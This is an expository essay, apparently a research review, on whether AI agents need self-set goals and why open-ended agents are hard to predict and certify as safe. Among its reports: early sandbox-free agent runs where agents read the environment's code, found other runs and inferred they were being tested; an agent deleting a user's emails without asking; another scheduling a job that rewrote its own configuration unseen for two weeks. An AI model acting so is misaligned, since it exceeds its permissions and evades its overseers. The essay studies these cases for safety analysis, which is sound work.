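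Larger models take on bigger projects. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) describes an online "village" where agents from several companies work together. In February 2026, the organisers told the agents to pick their own goals and urged them not to sleep, wait or monitor. According to a summary written by Claude, which may contain mistakes, GPT-5 made a checker for calendar files, Gemini 3 Pro made a dashboard for software projects, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a series of 52 essays on how agents work together. Several agents built a timeline of the village's history. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) covers an earlier free week, when projects ranged from generative art to news digests.

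### Agents that read everything and do nothing

Most agents in a much larger study did very little. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of realistic public-service records, such as budget proposals and hospital staffing tables. The records contained problems an agent could have noticed and dealt with, including gaps in the data and reviews awaiting a decision. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns each, the prompt was open-ended, for example "Do what you want."

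The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of these runs, but in 80.3 per cent they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. Only 18.7 per cent of the runs produced a file or a self-chosen task. In another 600 runs, the agents were asked for a summary. They produced something in 86 per cent of them, but read the records first in only half of those. A vaguer request to look at the files and see what needed doing gave almost the same results as the open-ended prompts.

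These agents may have been waiting for instructions rather than lacking interest. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no command for requesting one. Most of the ten models were also small or old. The most recent Claude model in these runs was Sonnet 4, which typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. On the island, it would have received an automatic message to carry on.

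Longer runs don't necessarily produce more initiative. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that chatted with people and each other on the messaging service Discord. At first they did almost nothing except react to messages, and they continued to start little activity themselves. This was probably partly because the underlying software's default instructions were that agents had no independent goals. Each agent's writing did become more distinctive over time.

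### What could an observer have predicted?

Someone who had watched a few of the island runs could have guessed that the next Opus 4.7 agent would probably stack cubes, make patterns and try to climb, because the island offers little else. The researchers also wrote their list of activities after watching recordings, so most of what happened was bound to fit it. And they had prevented some activities by running the agents in a sandbox. In early runs without one, agents read the island's source code, found other runs and started interacting with them. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were part of an experiment, and began taking notes on what it was testing.

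An agent's behaviour also varies with the model it uses. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, the share of open-ended runs that produced something ranged from zero for Gemma-3-12B to 90 per cent for Apertus-8B, and varied far less between the four kinds of public service. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports on 30-turn conversations between two copies of the same model. Pairs of GPT-5.2 tended to end up designing systems and procedures, whichever of five open-ended prompts they started from. Even when the prompt forbade this, they had produced a decision procedure by turn 22. The open model OLMo, however, showed no consistent pattern.

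A habit seen in one setting may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.1's philosophising in Szeider's study gave little reason to expect that its successor would go bowling. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their results with 1,000 runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder. The models that produced the most in one setting also tended to do so in the other (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order). The correlation was only 0.19 for how often they read the available records, although the nearly empty folder held just two such files.

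The order of events was much harder to predict. Nobody could have known from the starting conditions that one agent would climb the Spire in hour 2, another would climb it in hour 30, and a third would spend more than a day drawing with cubes. The agents can't necessarily predict their own behaviour either. One of Szeider's Gemini agents predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself.

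Once a discovery has turned up in a few runs, an observer can estimate how likely it is to turn up again. The formula used to predict the coffee machine's beep gives the next Opus 4.7 agent a (6 + 1)/(13 + 2) = 47 per cent chance of discovering the mid-jump throw within thirty hours. Before the first run, the designers couldn't have made even this rough estimate, because they didn't know there was anything to discover. They could have found out by reading the island's code closely, but a real kitchen has no such code.

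## Does greater intelligence require self-set goals?

The island agents found a throw that nobody had asked them to look for, and some researchers think AI can't go far beyond human ability without that kind of freedom. This is easily confused with the weaker claim that hard discoveries may depend on good goals, which a person or a program that assigns tasks could choose. Few people doubt that a capable agent must choose its own subgoals, but researchers disagree about whether it must also choose its final goal.

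### The argument from open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that any superhuman intelligence must be an open-ended system. Their reasoning has roughly five steps:

1. A superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People build up knowledge and technology by inventing new things without end, so a superhuman intelligence must be able to do this too.
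3. It must therefore be open-ended, so that people keep being surprised by it and learning from it.
4. A model trained on a fixed set of data can't do this for ever, because an observer who had learned everything in the data would eventually stop being surprised.
5. The system must therefore create its own knowledge by proposing ideas and testing them against evidence, and it must learn which data to learn from.

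The fourth step is open to doubt, as Hughes and colleagues partly acknowledge, because developers regularly retrain models on new data and a model can combine ideas in its context in new ways. Even so, Hughes and colleagues expected in 2024 that scaling up training on existing data would soon stop producing worthwhile gains. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think developers may get around a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate through interaction. That would fit the fifth step, but an agent can generate plenty of data while working on tasks people assign it.

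The examples in Hughes and colleagues' paper support this reading. They count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended during its training because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. But AlphaGo didn't choose to play Go, and people had decided what counts as winning. They mention agents that set their own goals as a "nuanced extension" of reinforcement learning, which is only one of four routes they sketch.

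Another example from Hughes and colleagues gives some support to self-set goals. AdA is an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, and a program picks the tasks from which the agent can learn most. After about a month of training, the agent mostly stops doing anything new to observers. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the size of its neural network and the limited variety of tasks. If every fixed goal space eventually stops producing new behavior, someone has to keep enlarging it, but the people who built the simulation could do that as well as the machine.

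The first step is also ambiguous between being able to choose goals and actually choosing them. Choosing good research questions is one of the tasks people do, so a system that outperforms us at everything must be good at that too. The same follows from Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, since large organisations set their own research programmes. But a system with this ability may still pursue only the goals people give it.

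### Stepping stones

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal. Vacuum tubes made early electronic computers possible, but the engineers who developed them weren't trying to build computers. A search that kept only what looked more like a computer would have discarded the tubes. Stanley and Lehman call such intermediate finds *stepping stones*, and they recommend collecting new and interesting things instead of pursuing a fixed objective.

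They had tested the idea in 2011 with simulated robots in two mazes. In one version, an evolutionary program kept the robots that ended up closest to the exit. Most runs got stuck in dead ends that came close to the exit but didn't lead to it. In the other version, the program ignored the exit and kept the robots that ended up somewhere new. In the harder maze, 39 of 40 runs that selected for novelty produced a robot that reached the exit, compared with 3 of 40 that selected for closeness.

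Hughes and colleagues give a later example, POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that have to cross them. POET periodically moves agents between courses. Some agents eventually cross courses that agents trained directly on those courses never manage, apparently because what they learned elsewhere helps.

These results are good evidence against scoring every step by its distance from one final goal, but weaker evidence that machines must choose their own goals. The robots in the maze had no goals, and people had written the novelty score. Each POET agent practises on the course it is given, and a program makes new courses by changing old ones slightly at random. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes had objectives, such as better radios, that differed from those of the people who later built computers. Thousands of researchers setting different goals could produce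 stepping stones in the same way, even if their machines only followed instructions.

The maze was also small enough that a search could try most places in it. Like the robot that keeps rearranging cutlery, a search for novelty in a much larger space may never come near anything useful.

### Who asks the questions?

Schmidhuber argues that a machine that could answer questions but not come up with good ones would be doing half of a scientist's job.

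This is true, but it doesn't follow that one machine has to both choose the questions and answer them. A supervisor may choose a question that a student then spends three years answering. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would take this division further by answering people's questions without pursuing goals of its own.

The division fails when people don't see what the machine sees. If the kitchen robot's owner never looks at the back of the fridge, she won't ask why the milk there keeps freezing. The robot finds frozen milk every morning, so it is better placed to raise the question. It could ask her whether finding the answer is worth an afternoon's work. If she says yes, the machine will have proposed the goal and a person will have chosen it.

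Schmidhuber's second reason for wanting machines to invent problems, as PowerPlay does, is that they learn from solving them. A human teacher could set suitable problems too, but would have to track the learner's abilities through thousands of exercises, which a program does far more easily. That makes self-invented practice useful, though it may not matter much who invents the problems. In Absolute Zero, training the model to write better tasks made little difference.

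### A planner that explores without curiosity

A counterargument comes from decision theory. Genewein and colleagues describe machine intelligence as a continuum whose endpoint, Universal AI, is well understood in theory. Marcus Hutter, a co-author, developed that theory around 2000. His ideal agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives each one a probability and revises the probabilities as it learns. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. It needs no added curiosity reward, because it explores whenever it expects exploring to increase its total reward.

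For example, suppose the kitchen robot has to make ten cups of coffee. The old machine reliably earns it 0.6 points per cup. A new machine is equally likely to earn either 1 point on every cup or nothing on every cup. Its first cup would earn 0.5 points on average, so a robot that planned only one cup ahead would never try it.

A robot that plans ahead knows that it can switch back. If the new machine turns out to be good, the robot earns 10 points. If it turns out to be bad, the robot loses one cup and earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 points. The average is 7.7, compared with 6 for staying with the old machine. With n cups to make, the two plans are worth

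try the new machine: 0.5n + 0.5 × 0.6(n − 1) = 0.8n − 0.3

stay with the old machine: 0.6n

Trying the new machine is better whenever there are at least two cups left to make. With only one left, the planner doesn't try it, because it could no longer use what it learned. A robot with a large enough curiosity reward would try the new machine anyway.

An ideal planner could explore well without curiosity as a separate motive, but nobody can build one, because it would have to consider infinitely many possible environments. A robot that has never seen a mug delivered may have no idea which cupboard to open, and it can't work out by planning that looking around will help. A curiosity reward works as a rule of thumb for agents that can't calculate how useful new knowledge would be.

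The planner can also go wrong if it starts out certain of something false. If it gives the new machine no chance of working, it will never test the machine, like the island agent that had written "Climbing is a dead end". A reward for novelty would still send the robot to the new machine, but a reward for expected information gain would not, because the robot calculates that gain from the same mistaken beliefs.

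The ideal planner investigates only what affects its reward. If nobody rewards it for baking, it has no reason to find out whether the oven heats evenly. People who want it to acquire general knowledge have to reward it for that knowledge, but they can't list in advance everything worth knowing.

### Problems that people posed

AI's recent results in mathematics are the most impressive evidence that self-set goals are unnecessary. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blow-up can happen under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's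 *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

People had chosen this goal decades earlier, and some of the ideas may have come from people too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies seeing that work. Either way, an assigned goal didn't prevent a superhuman feat of problem-solving.

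Genewein and colleagues list other achievements of the same kind. AI has found faster ways to multiply matrices, translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in less than two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in Linux. Searching for security holes is a much looser assignment than proving a particular theorem, because the AI has to decide where to look.

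The agents working on Navier–Stokes must have made a huge number of smaller decisions. If all 10,000 ran for the whole 88 hours and each had asked a person once an hour what to try next, they would have asked 880,000 questions. Answering one a minute would have taken more than seven years of full-time work. At this scale, agents have to choose their own subgoals, even when a single sentence states the final goal.

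A list of solved problems is also a biased sample. People have cared about famous problems for years, so they notice when a machine solves one. If a machine came up with an equally deep question of its own, few people would recognise its depth at first.

The supply of problems people pose could also become a bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of an AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If costs fall that far, people may run out of well-chosen questions long before they run out of computing power.

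### Curious robots and a tutor

The arguments so far concern what is possible in principle, but experiments can show how much curiosity helps in practice. *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2026) provides an unusually clear comparison. The researchers, at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), simulated a robot with two wheels, an arm, a low-resolution camera and 16 touch sensors. The robot had to obey commands such as "push left blue cone". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robots on 60 commands and tested them on the other 120.

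The reward had three parts:

reward = task reward + information gain + randomness of movement

The task reward came from obeying the command, and the information gain concerned the robot's beliefs about its situation. To test curiosity, the researchers removed the information gain. They trained ten robots of each kind and measured how often the robots obeyed commands they had never practised:

| Robots | Training epochs | Success on new commands |
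|---|---|---|
| With curiosity | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| Without curiosity | 60,000 | 41% |
| Without curiosity | 120,000 | 80.8% |

After the same amount of training, the curious robots succeeded about twice as often as those without curiosity. But with twice the training, the robots without curiosity nearly caught up. Curiosity made learning much faster, but there is little evidence here that it let the robots learn anything they couldn't have learned without it.

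In the middle of training, the curious robots often did things they hadn't been told to do. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes them knocking objects over "just to experiment". A tutor's voice probably made this play more useful, because it named any action that matched a possible command, even if the robot was supposed to be doing something else. A robot that pushed a cone for no particular reason could learn the words for pushing a cone. The most successful robots were curious about this voice as well as about what they saw and touched.

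However, the tutor set every goal, and the robots explored in order to achieve them. They also generalised much better when the tutor's commands were more varied. Curious robots trained on a third of 48 possible commands could obey only 25 per cent of the new ones, compared with 85 per cent when there were 180 possible commands. People who want a robot to generalise may gain as much from setting it more varied tasks as from making it curious.

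### Exploring before the task arrives

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards using versions of the same Dreamer agent. Each agent explored with no assigned goal influencing where it went, and built a world model from its experience. A new policy then learned a task by practising inside that world model.

On 25 tasks in which an agent controls a simulated body using its joint sensors, many of these agents did as well as agents trained on the task. In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best one reached 51 per cent of a task-trained agent's score, and many of the other rewards did no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect that Craftax is harder because its achievements build on each other over long stretches of play, which demands more of the agent's memory.

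The agents then practised Craftax itself for 500,000 steps. The best of them had explored using a reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies how new a situation is in the current episode by how new it is across all the agent's episodes. It scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice and needed about 3.1 million steps to match it.

That comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of free exploration that came first. Exploring saved only about 2.6 million steps of practice, so practising this one task from the start would have been quicker. If the same world model saved as much on a second task, the total savings would roughly match the steps spent exploring. Self-directed exploration is therefore more worthwhile when nobody knows yet what the agent will have to do, or when free exploration uses far fewer resources than practising the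 real task.

The study also suggests that curiosity helped more than self-set goals did. Agents rewarded for prediction error, uncertainty or novelty did best overall. Some of the others picked a skill at random and learned to perform it recognisably, which is closer to setting a goal. These agents did much worse when they had to learn from images. However, the world model didn't take the chosen skill into account, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

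MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study by Poli and colleagues, who tested curiosity in 275 infants and then let artificial networks choose which of 20 cognitive tasks to practise. The networks also had physical limits like those of a brain. Together, curiosity and these limits were enough to produce a range of brain-like features. This doesn't show that the combination is necessary, though, and the researchers had supplied all 20 tasks.

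### Induction Labs' terminal model

Language models may be a better guide to the future than small simulated robots. *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) described an experiment at the company Induction Labs in which a model explored a computer terminal, where users type commands and read the output. The company trained a world model on what the model found. This stage used no human-supervised data. The method reached up to five times more diverse states, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark held back from training.

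The benchmark appears to be a version of AgentWorldBench, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduced to score how well a language model simulates an environment. For a terminal, that would mean predicting what the computer prints after each command. If Induction Labs measured the same thing, its model is better at predicting terminal output but may not be better at using a terminal to get work done.

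GPT-5.6 Sol is also the wrong baseline for this question. It is a general-purpose model, and newer OpenAI models had already overtaken it by then. A model trained specifically to predict terminals might beat it however the developers collected the training data. A better test would be to train three copies of the same model on equal amounts of data: one on data from exploration it chose itself, one on data from random actions, and one on data from tasks that people picked.

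### Judging which research is worth doing

An AI that sets its own research goals needs good judgement about what is worth studying. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* by giving language models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would agree with those labels 77 per cent of the time.

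Guessing would score 50 per cent on average, but with only 92 pairs it would often score anywhere from 40 to 60, so the best model's result is only just distinguishable from luck. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The test covers only one field, and it measures agreement with experts who may be wrong about which proposals will work out. Choosing between two finished proposals is also different from thinking of a new one. Still, within the same few months, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, but showed little or no ability to pick the better of two research plans.

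AI models have become much better at solving problems without a matching improvement in judging which research questions are worth asking. One reason may be that a computer can check a proof, so developers can train models on vast numbers of attempts with clear right and wrong answers. Nobody can check the value of a research question so quickly. This uneven progress counts against the idea that greater intelligence depends on choosing one's own goals. It also suggests that a system that is very good at solving problems won't necessarily choose good ones if people let it.

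### Discoveries that nobody could request

Self-set goals, then, look unnecessary for problems that people can state. Curiosity often helps an agent learn faster, and exploring without a task can prepare it for later tasks, but longer or more varied practice on assigned tasks may work just as well.

The case for self-set goals is stronger when nobody knows there is anything to ask. The island's designers couldn't have asked for the mid-jump throw, because they didn't know about it. But they could have asked the agents to find out everything about throwing, and a diligent agent might have made the same discovery. An assignment can be so broad that the machine makes nearly all the interesting choices, even though the goal officially came from a person.

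Such discoveries require freedom, which people can grant in different degrees. A laboratory could let an AI pursue any question about a particular material for a week, then have scientists decide which of its questions deserve another month. That works as long as the scientists can read and understand the results in time. If machines raise questions far faster than people can review them, either reviewing slows the research or the machines decide what to study next. TASTE suggests that today's models aren't ready to make those decisions alone.

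## Why are such systems harder to predict?

The island agents showed that identical agents can soon diverge. In open-ended systems, one kind of unpredictability follows from the definition itself. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue from this definition that such systems pose safety problems that existing methods alone probably can't solve. Part of their argument holds, but several steps need premises beyond the definition.

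### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system makes. The system produces a series of *artifacts*, which could be Go strategies, obstacle courses or scientific papers. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to step t predicts the one at a later step T, and the *loss* ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is. With E for the average over chance events, the system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

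- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

If an observer stops learning, some later artifact will always be harder for them to predict. The longer they keep watching, the better they predict any given artifact.

Suppose the kitchen robot is inventing a soup. Each day it adds one step to the recipe, picking at random between two herbs, and the artifact for day T is the whole recipe so far. An owner who last looked on day t knows the first t steps and has to guess the rest, at a cost of 1 bit per step:

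ℓ(t, T) = T − t

If she stopped watching on day 1, her loss on day 10 is 9, and her chance of guessing the whole recipe is 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. If she kept watching until day 9, her loss is 1 and her chance is 1 in 2. The formula meets both conditions because T − t grows as T grows and shrinks as t grows.

A noisy television isn't open-ended. Its static stops being novel once the observer has learned how likely each pattern is, and if someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The recipe is open-ended because it keeps its earlier results, which help the observer predict later ones.

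Calling a list of random herbs open-ended seems odd. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose a loss that covers only what she wants to learn about, so an owner who doesn't care about herbs can ignore them. This makes the definition flexible, but two people can therefore watch the same robot and disagree about whether it is open-ended.

### The next step and the distant future

Many other loss formulas meet both conditions, and they differ greatly in what they imply for somebody who keeps watching:

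| Loss | Step 10, seen from step 1 | Step 100, seen from step 1 | Step 10, seen from step 9 | Step 100, seen from step 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T − t | 9 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| T² − t² | 99 | 9,999 | 19 | 199 |
| 1/t − 1/T | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |

In every row, the distant future is harder to predict than the near future, as the definition requires. But predicting the next step can get harder, get easier or stay equally hard. In the last row, even an observer who stopped at step 1 never has a loss above 1. A robot that shifts the salt by a smaller random distance each day could behave like this, and it would count as open-ended.

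Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design". That is true for an observer who has stopped learning, but for one who keeps learning, it depends on the system and on how much it does between observations. If the robot adds 100 steps to the recipe overnight, its owner's prediction loss in the morning is 100 bits, although each step was no harder to guess than the one before.

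### Unpredictable because it is competent

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) objects that novelty and learnability don't show that an agent is getting better at anything. It proposes a definition based on reward for *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions that earn that much on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep reaching reward levels whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

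A robot with four buttons eventually runs out of useful things to learn, because identifying the best button takes at most 2 bits. Zhu and Van Roy prove that several standard bandit problems have the same limit, including one with infinitely many unrelated options. They then construct a problem without this limit. It has an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value that is usually negative. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches and receives their total value plus noise. There are always more good switches to find, however much the agent has learned.

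The random soup fails this test, since neither herb earns more than the other. But unpredictability returns by another route, because standard information theory gives

bits needed to predict the action ≥ information the action carries about the environment ≥ bit-equivalent

for an observer who knows only what was known at the start. As the agent gets better, its actions become harder to predict for anyone who hasn't learned what it has learned. Nobody has to reward it for novelty. The same would be true of an agent working on an assigned goal in such an environment, so curiosity isn't the only source of this unpredictability.

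### From novelty to danger

Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition based on novelty and learnability. Their argument about safety runs roughly as follows:

1. For an observer who has seen the artifacts up to step t, some later artifacts always have a higher expected loss.
2. Lower loss means higher probability, so on average the observer gives those later artifacts a lower probability.
3. The observer therefore can't tell in advance whether later artifacts will be safe. In a series of scientific discoveries, for instance, one might make it easier to create a dangerous pathogen.
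4. A safety certificate issued at step t may therefore fail to cover what the system makes later.

The claim about probability is true of a single prediction but not of averages. With the usual logarithmic loss, an outcome to which the observer gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Compare two systems:

| | Probability given to what happens | Expected loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
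| Steady | Always 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Erratic | Almost 1 in 90% of cases, 2⁻²⁰ in the rest | 0.1 × 20 = 2 bits | 0.9 |

The erratic system has twice the expected loss of the steady one, yet the observer gives a much higher average probability to what it does. She is usually right, but one time in ten she sees something she had given odds of about a million to one against. An observer's usual success rate may therefore be a poor guide to how badly a system can surprise her, and a safety engineer might well prefer the steady system. The claim about probability isn't necessary to the argument, because a rising expected loss already makes the later artifacts harder to predict.

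The step from surprise to harm is a bigger problem. If the robot only ever chooses between parsley and chives, its owner's loss grows without limit and the soup is never dangerous. Sheth and colleagues write h(A) for the harm an artifact does and define its estimated risk as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | what the observer knows at step t]

An artifact is acceptable if this risk is at most a threshold ε. Certification fails if one artifact is acceptable and a later one is not. With two harmless herbs, h is always zero and certification never fails, however novel the recipe becomes. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the system will eventually reach something harmful. Sheth and colleagues concede that failure of alignment with human values is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone". The same is true of harm in general.

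The formula is also odd because it uses estimates of both risks made at step t. An observer who could calculate them would already know that the later artifact was too risky, and could certify the system as safe only until then. The formula doesn't cover the much worse case, in which her estimate stays low but is wrong.

A robot that keeps trying new things with knives and hot oil will probably do something dangerous eventually, even if no single action becomes riskier. If each new action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous action is 1 per cent after ten actions and 63 per cent after 1,000.

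There is also evidence that agents can become less safe as they change themselves. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, whose rate of unsafe completions on one test rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. In other experiments, agents with experience only of harmless tasks became easier to attack on later, high-risk ones. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that an unsafe influence can remain inactive between sessions and build up over several rounds of change. However, an agent can change itself while doing only assigned work, so these findings don't show that curiosity caused the decline in safety.

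Sheth and colleagues describe incidents that raise the same difficulty. An agent running on the OpenClaw software was still pursuing its task when it began deleting a user's emails, but after compressing its context, it had lost an instruction to ask first. Another OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. The second case fits the argument better, because a certification issued before the job first ran would no longer have applied to the changed agent.

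### Tracing what happened

Sheth and colleagues also argue that the behavior of open-ended systems is hard to trace to its causes. Small early differences grow, so a second run soon departs from the first. An investigator who changes one thing and runs the system again can't easily tell which later differences came from that change. The system also has no fixed objective that would explain its choices.

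The argument that such systems are hard to predict is strongest when it comes to repeating a run. On Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, people bred pictures by choosing which of several mutated images to keep. Finding an image of a recognisable object this way is very hard, and somebody who started again would be unlikely to find the same one. Yet the site's records preserve the ancestry of 9,758 published images. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses them to trace a picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. Anyone can look up how the car came about, even though nobody could have predicted it from the face.

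Such records are easy to keep when a program makes the variations itself. *Enhanced POET* (2020), which improved the POET program for evolving obstacle courses, includes a family tree of the first 100 courses from one run.

Influence is harder to trace when the artifacts are documents. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents lived on a simulated grid where they had to find food and died after at most 100 time steps. They could write texts that outlasted them. Another language model, called the AI Anthropologist, examined what each agent had known when it wrote a text and judged which earlier texts had influenced it. In one run, it traced a master plan for sharing energy back to notes about the agents' first encounters. The study attributes differences between runs to particular innovations and forms of organisation.

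A language model can also produce a convincing family tree that is wrong. A better check is to remove the supposed cause and run the system again several times. *TerraLingua* did this for texts in general. When agents couldn't read what others had written, they wrote an average of 3.3 texts each instead of 5.3, although their populations lasted longer. The island study did it for individual beliefs by deleting them from an agent's notes. Investigators can therefore identify a cause if they can restore an earlier state and have the resources to repeat the runs. They often can in a simulation, but they can't return a real kitchen to exactly how it was before.

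### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI faces a trilemma between speed (how fast the system produces new artifacts), novelty (how original those artifacts are) and safety (respecting constraints and avoiding harm). They write that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third". They call this trade-off structural but don't derive it, and their definition doesn't include speed. In the same discussion they make the weaker claim that nobody can maximise all three at once.

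The main example is again OpenClaw. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days and a registry of over 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. These figures are consistent with the trilemma, but also with any software growing too quickly for its security team.

The soup robot is a counterexample to the strong claim, because it could add steps twice as fast and choose among twenty harmless herbs instead of two without making the soup any less safe.

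A mathematical result supports this. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies an agent that explores without a task so that it can handle any task later. During each attempt, its expected harm must stay below a limit. The agent starts with one routine known to be safe. Then, among routines whose estimated harm, plus an allowance for error, stays within the limit, it tries the one it is most uncertain about. As its world model improves, more routines qualify.

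Huang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent never exceeds the limit. It also needs as many attempts as the best unrestricted methods, up to a constant factor. They note that this would be impossible if the agent started with no information. Someone has to supply the safe routine and a measure of harm, and the proof covers only fixed environments with a fairly simple structure. The result shows that safe exploration isn't always slower, but it doesn't disprove the trilemma for open-ended systems.

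A different trilemma comes with more mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of AI agents can't keep improving itself, cut itself off from human input and remain as safe as it was. Such a society trains only on samples of its own output, so it can't gain information about what people consider safe:

I(human standards; agents at round t + 1) ≤ I(human standards; agents at round t)

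where I is mutual information. However, the inequality allows the information to stay the same for ever. To show that safety declines, Wang and colleagues assume that behaviour missing from a round's samples tends to fade. Their formal conclusion is that isolated systems "typically" become less safe, though their abstract calls a safe one impossible. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, published nine months later, still treats it as an open question whether agents can stay safe without any human input.

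Trade-offs between speed, novelty and safety often come from a shortage of attention. If the soup robot makes ten changes a day and its owner checks every evening, she has up to 10 bits to catch up on, or up to 100 if it makes 100 changes. She can slow the robot down, limit it to changes she finds easier to predict, or accept more risk. She can also check more often or get help, two options the trilemma leaves out.

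### Which systems qualify, and for how long?

No experiment can confirm that a system is open-ended forever, because the definition covers every future step. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. They count AlphaGo, AdA and POET as open-ended on this basis, though AdA only for about a month of training.

*Enhanced POET* measured POET's progress by counting new obstacle courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any agent so far and that the system later solved. The original program's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds because it could build only a few kinds of obstacle. The enhanced version could draw landscapes of any shape, and it was still producing new challenges when the experiment ended at 60,000 rounds, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. This count doesn't measure how well an observer could have predicted the challenges,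 which is the test in the definition.

How hard a system is to predict also depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaGo's strategies, while an average player would eventually stop understanding them. Open-ended systems can also leave some strategies unexplored. Researchers later found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

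Biological evolution has lasted far longer than any of these programs. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) calls evolution "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales, but notes that researchers don't agree on a definition of open-endedness.

Language models do much worse. According to Hughes and colleagues, a model trained on fixed data may seem open-ended to people only because they can't remember all of that data. Putting several models together doesn't necessarily help. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no topic or outside information. They did this three times with each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

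The groups kept using new words, but the meaning of what they said soon stopped changing. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning, the last 500 rounds were on average 0.19 away from the first ten. Using only the first 50 rounds, the researchers could partly predict where a conversation would settle, with an average error of 0.06. None of 13 remedies reliably helped. With one small model, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary about 36-fold, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02. An observer interested in the ideas would see very little novelty, even though the exact words might still seem new to someone trying to guess them.

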